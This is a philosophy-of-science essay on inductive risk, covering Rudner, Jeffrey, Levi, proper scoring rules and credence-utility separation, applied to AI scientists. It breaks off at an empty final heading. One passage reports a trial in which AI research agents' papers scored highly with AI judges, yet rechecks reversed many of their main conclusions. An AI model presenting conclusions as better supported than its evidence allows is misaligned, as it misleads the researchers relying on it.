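# Whether an AI scientist's judgments about the cost of error can be separated from its beliefs

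## What inductive risk is and what separating it from belief would mean

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. No finite set of observations proves a general hypothesis, so a scientist may be wrong to accept one or wrong to reject it. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether judging this is part of the scientist's own work or belongs to whoever later uses the results. The argument now matters in practice because developers have begun to build AI scientists, trained systems that carry out research steps themselves, from choosing methods to stating conclusions. Every such system weighs the two kinds of error against each other in some way, whether or not anyone chose how.

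Much of the later debate goes back to a contrast Rudner (1953) drew in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. One hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient. The other, based on a sample, is that a lot of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. If the evidence makes each hypothesis 98 percent probable, a manufacturer can sensibly ship the buckles but hold back the drug, because a mistake about the buckles would lead to some returned belts, while a mistake about the drug would kill people. Rudner conceded that both examples come from factory quality control, but he thought the point applied generally. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded, before the first atomic detonation, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow.

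### Rudner's argument

Others had argued that science involves values because having a science at all reflects a value, choosing one problem over another does too, and scientists are human and have preferences. Rudner thought these were poor reasons. An opponent can grant them all and reply that they concern what happens before or around scientific procedure. Rudner wanted to show that the procedure itself requires a value judgment. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, lays out the reasoning in four steps, given here in slightly plainer words.

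1. A scientist, acting as a scientist, accepts or rejects hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis, the scientist assigns it a probability and decides that the probability is high enough; to reject it, the scientist decides that the probability is not.
3. Deciding whether a probability is high enough requires a value judgment.
4. Therefore a scientist, acting as a scientist, makes value judgments.

The second step rests on the fact that no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so somebody has to decide when to stop asking for more. The examples of the drug and the buckles support the third step. Rudner meant value judgments in the ordinary ethical sense, such as judgments about harm to people. Philosophers now discuss this in terms of non-epistemic values, which are ethical, social or practical, as opposed to aims of inquiry such as accuracy or explanatory power.

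Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, defines a false positive as accepting a false experimental hypothesis and a false negative as rejecting a true one. Her example is testing dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants, on laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer even without a dose, so researchers must decide how large the difference between dosed and undosed groups has to be before they attribute it to the chemical. A stricter level of statistical significance requires a larger difference, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and a laxer level does the reverse. To reduce both errors, researchers need a better test or more animals.

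At the customary five percent level, a chemical with no effect will still produce a "significant" result about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook of his day that attributed such levels to established practice rather than to any rigid theoretical justification. Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on the hypothesis being tested. Releasing a poisonous batch of a drug is a false positive for the hypothesis that the drug is safe and a false negative for the hypothesis that it is toxic.

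Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the first step, holding that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities, not to accept hypotheses. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that assigning a probability is itself an acceptance. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the second step concerns what to believe and the third how to act, and that only decisions about how to act need value judgments. Henschen thinks that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither objection. Still, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the value-free ideal of science that Rudner opposed appears to have lost support among philosophers since 2000, though it leaves open whether the debate has ended.

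### Credence, utility and loss

Carl Hempel, from whom the term "inductive risk" comes, made a distinction in *Science and Human Values* (1960) that helps show what separation would mean. Science needs rules of confirmation, which determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It also needs rules of acceptance, which determine how strong that support must be before the hypothesis enters the body of scientific knowledge. Hempel held that value judgments can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. If a scientist arguing for a radiation belt around the earth gave as one of the grounds that it is good to ascertain the truth, colleagues would dismiss it as irrelevant.

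By contrast, nobody can call a rule of acceptance adequate without first assigning a value to each of its four possible results: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one, or rejecting a true one. Hempel found these values harder to assign in pure research, where no application is in view. He thought they would have to reflect the goal of a reliable, extensive and systematic body of knowledge.

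Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, turns Hempel's line into arithmetic. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a hypothesis, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it:

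EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

On the standard theory an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The chance of rain and the ranking of the three outcomes are the same in both versions, and only the distances between the utilities differ. A ranking is therefore not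 enough to settle a choice. Similarly, telling a laboratory only that a poisoned patient is worse than a wasted batch does not determine how much evidence it should demand.

*Loss* is utility with the sign reversed: the cost of a given decision in a given state of the world. It is the handier notion for decisions to accept or reject. Write *p* for the credence that the drug is safe, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the hypothesis carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false positive; rejecting it carries *p* times the loss from a false negative. Accepting is the better choice when

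*p* > loss(false positive) ÷ [loss(false positive) + loss(false negative)].

The quantity on the right is the *evidential threshold*, the credence above which the agent should accept the claim or act on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly discarding a good batch means a loss of 1 unit in both of Rudner's cases, while shipping bad buckles means a loss of 3 and shipping a poisonous drug a loss of 1,000. The threshold is then 0.75 for the buckles and about 0.999 for the drug. At a credence of 0.98 that the batch is good, the expected loss from shipping is 0.06 for the buckles and 20 for the drug, compared with 0.98 for discarding either batch.

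In this scheme, evidence changes *p*, a judgment about harm sets the losses, and neither can replace the other. Hempel made a similar point with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows every law of nature and the complete state of the universe, and so can calculate the whole future. A person facing a moral choice could ask the demon for the consequences of every option in detail, but would still have to decide which consequences were best, because even perfect predictions don't supply the utilities.

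### AI scientists and their training

The systems that raise this question in late 2026 are mostly large language models with access to scientific literature, data and code. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, OpenScientist. A human scientist defines the question, and the system searches the literature, generates hypotheses, runs analyses and reports what it finds. Domain experts evaluated it on five biomedical case studies. In one, it used proteins in blood plasma to build a model that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data the evaluators had withheld.

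In a larger trial, the discussion platform alphaXiv had many such agents work together for twelve weeks, ending in November 2026. Agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 manuscripts, while people set the general directions and the budgets. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers without knowing who had written them. The agents averaged 9.32 out of 10 for how well their conclusions matched their evidence, and comparable human preprints averaged 7.23. Yet rechecks that reran code and compared it with experimental data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, as Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) reports. Those cases had already drawn serious criticism, so they don't give an error rate for the whole trial,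 and the organisers' account has not been peer reviewed. Even so, half is a large share, and a paper that sounds well matched to its evidence is poor proof that the agent demanded enough evidence before writing it.

Developers train the underlying models in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing that includes scientific papers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from a checker, such as a program that runs code against tests or verifies a proof, or from a grader, which may be a person or another model applying a list of criteria. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* suggests that AI companies invest in science probably because it is the best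 way to improve their models, which would make research both a use of the models and a source of training for them.

The quality of feedback varies greatly by field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that verifying a candidate solution in mathematics or program search takes almost no effort, and can often be done as soon as the system produces it. Biomedical experiments are slow, expensive and only partly informative, so AI scientists in that field have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

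Any scoring scheme of this kind contains a loss function, even if nobody wrote it down. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct claim and nothing for either a wrong claim or a decision to withhold judgment. A system that maximises its score will assert its best guess at any credence above zero. If the grader instead deducts nine points for a wrong claim, the system will assert its best guess only when its credence exceeds 0.9. Training would therefore favour very different habits under the two schemes, even though the evidence and the task are the same.

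### Three senses of "separable"

The claim that an AI scientist's weighing of errors is separable from its beliefs could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

*Separable in theory* means that an ideal agent's choices can be written as the product of one credence function and one utility function, summed over the possible states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the classic result, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they can be represented as maximizing expected utility with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. One axiom, which bears directly on inductive risk, requires roughly that the size of the prize not change which of two events the agent would rather bet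 on. An agent who would stake ten dollars on rain rather than snow, but a thousand on snow rather than rain, has let the stakes affect its judgment of which is more likely. The uniqueness of the probability function depends on strong axioms. In the decision theory that Jeffrey later developed, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

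A working system's utilities and credences are *separable in use* if changing only the stated utilities changes its decisions as it should and leaves its credences unchanged. If a user says that a false positive is now ten times as bad, the system should require more evidence before it clears the drug, but should give the same probability as before that the drug is safe. A system could fail to do this even if the theory holds for ideal agents. For example, a language model might lower its stated probability of safety when the prompt mentions that the patients are children. Success would not prove that the theoretical claim holds for that system, since it might respond correctly to every change in utilities that anyone tries and still violate Savage's axioms elsewhere.

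A system is *separable in training* if developers can train its research ability without fixing how it weighs errors. A system might be separable in use but not in training. For example, training might have made it favor quick positive findings, a tendency that an explicit instruction overrides but that returns whenever no one has stated the costs. Conversely, developers might train two equally able systems, one cautious and one bold, and so show that ability doesn't determine how a system weighs errors, yet neither system might change its conduct when a user states new costs.

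People who build or govern an AI scientist need to know when its values get decided. If its weighing of errors can be separated from its beliefs, both in training and in use, developers can train for research ability first and let users specify later how bad each error would be. A hospital could do this for a drug trial, or a manufacturer for its buckles, and either could revise the figures without retraining the AI. If the two can't be separated, the training text and the graders' scores may already have settled much of this before anyone writes a specification. Rudner raised a similar worry about human scientists in 1953, warning that those who make such value decisions unconsciously leave an essential part of their method "scientifically out of control".

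## The case that values enter only through an adjustable utility function

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that if a scientist's job is to accept and reject hypotheses, then scientists must make value judgments. But the same hypothesis serves many purposes, and a mistake about it does more harm in some than in others, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit them all. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist's job is instead to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and that the people who use those probabilities should add the utilities. On this view, values enter research only through a utility function, which a user can change without changing the evidence or anyone's beliefs.

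### One hypothesis, many uses

Jeffrey began by arguing that people can act on a probable hypothesis without accepting it as certain, which some of his contemporaries denied. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake will bear a skater. An even one-dollar bet that it will has an expected gain of 60 cents (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1), so it is worth taking. Walking onto the ice is the same kind of decision, except that the possible outcomes are an afternoon's skating and a soaking. The skater can't adjust the stakes, but neither can a racetrack gambler who must take or leave the odds on offer, and neither has to become certain of anything. People can even act on hypotheses they think are almost certainly false. In a playful reconstruction of Plato's *Meno*, Jeffrey gave knowledge a utility of 1,000 and found that inquiry was rational even if it had only a 0.001 chance of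 producing knowledge.

Jeffrey then asked what it would involve to accept a hypothesis outright. Suppose a manufacturer tests a sample from a lot of polio vaccine and finds no active virus, which makes it probable to some degree that the whole lot is clean. Whether that probability is high enough depends on what happens if the lot is contaminated, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" contains no information about that. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and nobody can assign utilities to accepting and rejecting the hypothesis until someone specifies the use. The gap is easy to miss in Rudner's factory examples because everyone knows what a factory does with a good batch. The problem is worse for a proposed law of nature, which bears on so many different decisions that Jeffrey thought it meaningless to speak of *the* cost of accepting it by mistake.

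Jeffrey also gave a general rule for choosing between two acts. For each possible state of the world, the agent subtracts the utility of the second act from that of the first and multiplies the difference by its credence in that state. It then adds up the results and chooses the first act if the sum is positive. For the vaccine, this rule gives the same evidential threshold as before, L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN), where L_FP is the loss from wrongly accepting the lot and L_FN is the loss from wrongly rejecting it. Doubling both losses doesn't change the threshold, so a user only has to specify how many times worse one error is than the other.

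Jeffrey gave no numbers in his vaccine example. Suppose that using a contaminated lot is 999 times as bad as discarding a clean one if the vaccine is for children, and 9 times as bad if it is for monkeys. Suppose also that the evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that the lot is clean.

| Patients | L_FP : L_FN | Threshold | Expected loss from using the lot | Expected loss from withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
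| Children | 999 : 1 | 0.999 | 49.95 | 0.95 |
| Monkeys | 9 : 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The physician should withhold the vaccine and the veterinarian should use it. Announcing that the hypothesis is accepted would therefore give the physician bad advice, and announcing that it is rejected would give the veterinarian bad advice. Jeffrey noted that applying the strictest threshold to everyone would not help, because the verdict would then be wrong for every less demanding use. The scientist can either give both of them the figure 0.95 and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each use. Neither option involves accepting the hypothesis once and for all.

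Computer scientists have since looked for predictors that work with many loss functions in this way, and Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" relies on a similar separation between beliefs and values.

### Choosing a method

Scientists also pick a test, choose a sample size and decide how to read unclear results before they have a probability to report, and each choice makes some errors more likely than others. A defender of separation can reply that choosing a method is another decision under uncertainty, made using the same utilities as the final decision.

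Suppose a laboratory must screen a drug that it believes has a 0.10 chance of being toxic. It can run only one of two tests. Test X has a sensitivity of 0.99, meaning that it flags 99 percent of toxic drugs, and a specificity of 0.80, meaning that it clears 80 percent of safe ones. Test Y has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The laboratory will discard the drug if the test flags it and release it otherwise. Discarding a safe drug (a false alarm) carries a loss of 1, and releasing a toxic one (a miss) carries a loss of *M*.

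With X, the probability of a miss is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. With Y, the corresponding figures are 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The expected costs are therefore

X: 0.001*M* + 0.18

Y: 0.02*M* + 0.009

Test X is better exactly when 0.019*M* exceeds 0.171, that is, when *M* exceeds 9. If a miss costs a laboratory 3, it should choose Y, which has an expected cost of 0.069, against 0.183 for X. If a miss costs 30, it should choose X, which has an expected cost of 0.21, against 0.609 for Y. Two such laboratories could agree on the chance of toxicity and the error rates of both tests and still rightly choose different tests.

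The cost of a miss also determines how much evidence to gather. Suppose that releasing a toxic drug costs 1,000, which puts the threshold for release at about 0.999. A clean result on X raises the credence that the drug is safe from 0.90 to only 0.9986. One run of X is therefore useless, because the laboratory would discard the drug whatever the result, at an expected cost of 0.9. Two clean runs with independent errors would raise the credence to 0.99998. Running X twice and releasing the drug only if both runs are clean has an expected cost of 0.334, so the two runs are worth doing if together they cost less than 0.566. Values can therefore affect every step of a study while entering only through one number, in this example *M*.

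Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that errors at early stages, such as a pathologist misreading a slide, add up to the total risk of error in the final hypothesis. Where that risk is hard to estimate, he says, scientists can give bounds. Suppose 20 slides clearly show tumors and 10 are borderline. The pathologist can report between 20 and 30 tumors without deciding whether overregulating the chemical would be worse than underregulating it. Henschen infers that the total risk can't be lower than the risk at any one stage. This seems too strong, since one misread slide often leaves the verdict on a chemical unchanged. But separation requires only that early errors matter through their effect on later decisions.

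The two tests also show a limit to Jeffrey's division of labor, because someone has to choose a test before there is any probability to report. Suppose that a laboratory can run only one test for two users, who assign losses of 3 and 30 to a miss. Running X gives the first user a loss 0.114 higher than that user's preferred test would, and running Y gives the second user a loss 0.399 higher. Jeffrey's conflict between the physician and the veterinarian now arises in the choice of test. If the two users count equally, the laboratory should run X, and values still enter only through the utility function. But the laboratory now has to know both users' utilities, and decide how much each user counts, before it starts work.

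### Why honest probabilities score best

Jeffrey's scheme also depends on scientists reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.9995 that the vaccine is clean but reports 0.995 out of concern for the children. A physician with a threshold of 0.999 will then withhold a vaccine she would have used if she had known the scientist's real credence. Her threshold already allows for the harm to children, so the scientist's caution counts it a second time. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* similarly argues that if scientists and policy makers both take social consequences into account, their decisions are liable to be skewed.

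Weather forecasters faced a version of this problem in the 1940s. A forecaster whose employer grades forecasts may find it easier to work out which forecast will get a good grade than what the weather will be. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score intended to remove the incentive to hedge. For each occasion, the score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability of each possible class of event and the outcome, which is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. It then averages these totals over all occasions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2.

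To see why honesty pays under this score, let a forecaster have credence *p* in rain and report *q*. If it rains, the score is 2(1 − *q*)², and if it stays dry, it is 2*q*². The expected score is

2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*² = 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If its credence is 0.95, it expects a score of 0.095 from reporting 0.95 and 0.100 from reporting 0.90. Some plausible-looking scores reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the distance between the reported probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.095 for reporting 0.95 but only 0.05 for claiming certainty.

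Brier gave an example in which rain fell on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 0.3 every time would score 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would give a worse score, 0.44. Predicting no rain every time would score 0.60, worse still, even though that prediction would be right on seven of the ten occasions.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true credence. The Brier score is strictly proper and does not include the losses L_FP and L_FN, so a scientist whose credence is 0.95 does best to report 0.95 whether the vaccine is for children or for monkeys. Grading an AI scientist's stated probabilities this way would not set an evidential threshold, whereas awarding points for right claims and deducting them for wrong ones would.

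Strictly proper rules differ in how they penalize errors of different sizes, so someone who cares more about being confidently right may prefer a different rule from someone who cares more about never being badly wrong. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz argues that strictly proper rules can't justify differences in credence based on such values. In one of her examples, adapted from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win; the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Under any strictly proper rule, each person expects their own credence to be the most accurate, so switching to another such rule gives neither of them a reason to change it.

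Pettigrew (2021) argues in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* that people may rationally differ in their attitudes to epistemic risk, the risk of having inaccurate beliefs, and so may rationally have different credences on the same evidence. If he is right, values about accuracy do affect credences, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to change a credence because the patients are children.

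The calculation behind proper scoring assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score, so a scientist who also cares what physicians do with the forecast may still shade it. Honest forecasts can also be poorly calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found some relationship between the stated probabilities and how often it rained, but also signs that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

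### Levi's epistemic utilities

Isaac Levi also wanted to keep ethical values out of scientific inference, but he thought that scientists do accept hypotheses. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, reports that Levi in 1960 likened Jeffrey's remedy to "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Levi replied to Rudner that a person can accept a hypothesis without having a practical objective. He agreed that scientists need some minimum probability for acceptance, but denied it follows that their preferences, or the interests of the people they serve, set that minimum. Levi held that scientists may have to make a value judgment in committing themselves to the canons of inference, the general rules for drawing conclusions, but need make no more after that. Audi points out that Levi did not say in 1960 whether the canons would give every investigator the same minimum.

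Audi applies the distinction to Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, plan further tests, and meanwhile refuse, as a responsible moral agent, to support its general use. The same scientist might take the drug in a life-or-death emergency. Accepting a claim thus involves being willing to act on it in some circumstances, but it doesn't settle what to do in all of them. The threshold formula still applies to each action, but it no longer determines what the scientist accepts.

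Levi later turned this into a formal theory, which Seidenfeld describes in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. An investigator starts with a question that has *k* possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The value of accepting an answer depends on whether it is true and how informative it is, and the theory requires that any true answer be worth more than any false one. To maximize expected utility, the investigator rejects every answer whose credence is below *b*/*k* and accepts that the truth lies among the rest. The number *b*, between 0 and 1, is the investigator's boldness, or willingness to risk error for the sake of information.

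For example, suppose a patient's liver damage has three possible causes, with credences of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 that stay the same whatever the value of *b*. If *b* is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.1, and the investigator rules out only the third cause. If *b* is 0.6, the cutoff is 0.2, and the investigator rules out the second cause too and accepts the first. If *b* is 0, the investigator rules out nothing.

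The rule also avoids a well-known problem with accepting any claim that is probable enough. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Someone who accepted every claim with a probability of at least 0.999 would believe that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Under Levi's rule, the investigator's credence that a given ticket will win is 1/1,000, which is never below the rejection threshold of *b*/1,000, so the investigator rules out no ticket and suspends judgment.

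Hempel (1981), in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, used the term "epistemic utility" for the value that accepting a hypothesis has for pure research. He thought Rudner was right that acceptance requires value judgments, but wrong that they must be moral. On his account, adding a hypothesis to the body of scientific knowledge is an action whose purpose is to increase that knowledge. Hempel had earlier tried measuring the value of a true addition by how much information it added, and counted a false one as an equal loss. He admitted that this brought back the lottery problem, and thought a better measure would include simplicity and explanatory power.

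Levi's approach keeps credences separate from values, but it needs both epistemic utilities for deciding what to accept and practical utilities for deciding what to do. Somebody still has to choose the boldness, *b*. Two investigators with identical credences about the liver damage will publish different conclusions if one sets *b* at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, and the evidence about the liver can't settle which of them is right. An AI scientist that states conclusions in Levi's sense would therefore need a boldness setting as well as the losses its users supply.

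Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend a position close to Levi's. They argue that scientists can set evidential thresholds on epistemic grounds. They point out that a significance threshold is used to decide whether an experiment has found a real effect in its data, whereas accepting a theoretical claim takes corroboration by several methods. They accept that scientists may reasonably disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, but doubt that social values would resolve such disagreements, since people disagree about those values too.

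Henschen notes that Levi's and Jeffrey's replies can't both be right, because Levi requires scientists to decide what to believe, while Jeffrey denies that their job includes accepting hypotheses. Jeffrey's reply is the simpler basis for an AI scientist with adjustable utilities, because the system would only need to report credences.

### Jeffrey's doubts and later defenses

Jeffrey listed serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that they might be fatal, though he insisted that they could not rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses. His account presupposes a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Even with such a theory, scientists would find it very hard to apply in practice. The account also looks nothing like ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a degree of confirmation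 for each.

Separation needs a theory of confirmation, which is a particular problem because a credence depends on the scientist's prior as well as on the evidence. In the example of the two tests, the prior chance of toxicity was 0.10, and one clean result on X left the credence in safety at 0.9986, just short of the 0.999 threshold. With a prior of 0.01, the same result would have given 0.9999, and the laboratory could have released the drug. A scientist who chose the lower prior to get the drug to patients sooner would have put a value judgment into the probability, and a user who received only the final figure could not remove it. Rudolf Carnap, whose theory of confirmation was the leading one at the time, tried to make degrees of confirmation a matter of logic. But his theory allows many confirmation functions, and Jeffrey noted that Carnap himself called the choice among them a practical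 decision.

Many statisticians of the period held that in many cases nobody can justify numerical priors. For such cases Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax criterion, under which an experimenter chooses the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey replied that the result still depends on the losses for a particular use, so the best procedure for the child may differ from the best one for the monkey. Wald had also proved that, under weak conditions, a Bayesian who starts from the least favorable prior would make the minimax choice. Which prior is least favorable depends on the losses. Two minimax experimenters with the same data but different values therefore act as if they had different beliefs, each assuming the worst case for their own losses. Jeffrey granted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but nobody had explained when. His comparison suggests that doing without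 priors makes beliefs harder to separate from values, because the implied beliefs then change with the losses.

Rudner objected that assigning a probability is itself an acceptance, which Jeffrey counted among the weightiest difficulties. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other hypotheses. Douglas thinks this answer leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities, though Henschen thinks a vicious regress is unlikely. A person can be 95 percent confident of something without accepting any statement about their own confidence. But a scientist who publishes the figure 0.95 is asserting something, and a reader may fairly ask how carefully the scientist checked it.

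Hempel added that even a scientist who reports only probabilities must calculate them from evidence, and so apparently must accept some statements as evidence. A laboratory that computes the chance of toxicity from a count of tumors has already accepted the count. A strict Bayesian can instead assign a probability that each slide shows a tumor, but the calculation is then longer and there are more priors to defend.

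In *For Values in Science*, Brown describes a near consensus against the value-free ideal among philosophers who work on the subject, but Jeffrey's reply still has defenders. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, argues that letting values into judgments of evidence conflicts with accepted principles of science ethics, and that a Bayesian model of belief is a suitable alternative to the way scientists now represent belief. Dressel argues that an ideal Bayesian scientist need not make non-epistemic value judgments, at least not in a way that undermines the value-free ideal, but in some cases ought to use non-epistemic values anyway.

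## The case that values enter every step of research

Jeffrey's division of labor works only if a scientist can arrive at a probability without first weighing how bad an error would be. Rudner doubted this in 1953 because he thought settling on a probability is itself a decision. Later critics have examined the decisions that produce the probability, such as how to classify a blurry tissue slide or how many wealth groups to put in an economic model. Some of them now hold that values affect every one of these decisions and that nobody can remove their influence afterwards.

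### Whether reporting a probability is already a decision

Rudner argued that assigning a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. If he is right, a scientist who weakens "the vaccine is clean" to "there is a 0.95 probability that the vaccine is clean" still has to decide whether the evidence for the new hypothesis is strong enough.

Jeffrey's answer is that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This works well for someone placing a bet, whose credence shows in the odds she will take, but less well for a laboratory that must choose among several ways to calculate a probability. Jeffrey conceded in a footnote that the difficulty might return "at a deeper level" even in Carnap's theory, because someone has to choose the confirmation function, the rule that turns evidence into a degree of confirmation.

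A family of such rules that Carnap published in 1952 shows how much can hang on the choice. Each rule has a number, λ, which sets how slowly the scientist learns from experience. If *c* of the *n* batches tested so far were clean, the degree of confirmation that the next batch will be clean is

(*c* + λ/2) ÷ (*n* + λ).

After 20 clean batches, a scientist who sets λ at 2 calculates the probability that the next batch is clean as 21/22, or about 0.95. A scientist who sets λ at 20 gets 30/40, or 0.75. A user who requires a probability of at least 0.9 would accept the next batch on the first scientist's advice but refuse it on the second's. Nobody can tell from the 20 batches which value of λ is right.

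Carnap called this choice practical, and Rudner would have taken that to mean it involves values. In his 1953 paper, Rudner discussed Carnap's distinction between questions that arise within a language, such as whether there are black swans, and questions about which language to adopt, which Carnap considered practical. Rudner compared choosing a language to deciding whether to have a Democratic or a Republican administration, and called both value questions. He then appealed to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that there is no sharp line between adopting a language and accepting an ordinary hypothesis, and concluded that scientists make value judgments throughout their work.

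This seems too quick, because Jeffrey's footnote shows only that someone has to make a choice the evidence doesn't dictate, not that harm to patients has to guide that choice. A scientist may adopt a language because it is convenient, or a value of λ because it has predicted well in similar cases. Convenience and predictive success are aims of inquiry of the kind Levi and Hempel allowed.

*Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015), by the philosopher Daniel Steel, extends Rudner's reply to the inputs of a Bayesian calculation. The calculation needs a prior and a likelihood model, which gives the probability of each result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Steel holds that scientists accept or reject these probabilities just as they do hypotheses. If the argument from inductive risk is sound, he says, non-epistemic values can therefore affect how strongly evidence confirms a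 hypothesis, as well as how much confirmation is enough.

The laboratory that ran test X twice on a drug with a 0.10 chance of being toxic got two clean results. These raise its credence that the drug is safe to 0.99998, but only if the two runs err independently. If whatever makes the test go wrong once makes it go wrong again on the same drug, the second run adds nothing, and the credence stays at 0.9986, just below the threshold of about 0.999 for releasing the drug. Whether the laboratory releases the drug therefore depends on a likelihood model that the two results do little to test.

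A Bayesian can reply that the laboratory should weight both models by how probable it thinks each one is. On these figures, it should release the drug if its prior credence that the errors are independent is above about 0.33. This turns the choice between models into another credence, as a defender of separation wants. But someone still has to set that credence, perhaps from experience with similar tests, and decide when to stop asking where that experience came from.

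*Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that values enter through this decision. A scientist can consider more or fewer possible sources of error and state a more or less precise probability, and each option has advantages and disadvantages. The paper also cites Steel's point that people's degrees of belief are often indeterminate and need not obey the axioms of probability. If Steel is right, Jeffrey's scientist may have no exact credence to report, and producing one would involve some invention.

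Even so, it doesn't follow that the laboratory should let the danger to patients lower its credence that the errors are independent. If it did, and then applied a threshold of 0.999 because of the same danger, it would count the harm twice, like the scientist in the previous example who shaded a vaccine forecast. The danger is a good reason to spend longer checking whether the errors are independent. Steel's argument makes it hard to maintain that credences are always free of values, but it leaves open whether scientists should keep them as free of values as they can.

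In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele asks in what form scientists can pass on what they believe. Rudner had assumed that they must declare a hypothesis accepted or rejected. Steele generalizes this assumption, so an adviser who gives up flat acceptance still has to make value judgments. She also tries to complete Rudner's reply about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. A gambler can act on a credence without stating it, while an adviser has to put something on record for other people to use.

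The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. Suppose an author's credence in a claim lies somewhere between 88 and 92 percent. Writing "very likely" may make policy makers too confident, and writing "likely" may make them too complacent, so the author has to consider which would be worse. Publishing the range would avoid this dilemma. The author would still have to decide where the range ends, but a small shift in an endpoint should matter much less than a change of category.

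Readers may also misunderstand what such a figure measures. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, finds that the panel calculates likelihoods by both classical and Bayesian methods, so its figures are neither all frequencies nor all credences. He proposes reading each one as a score for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the best method available. Jeffrey expects users to multiply credences by utilities, but if Dethier is right, some of the most carefully worded probabilities in policy advice are not credences, and treating them as credences requires a further assumption.

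### An ideal scientist

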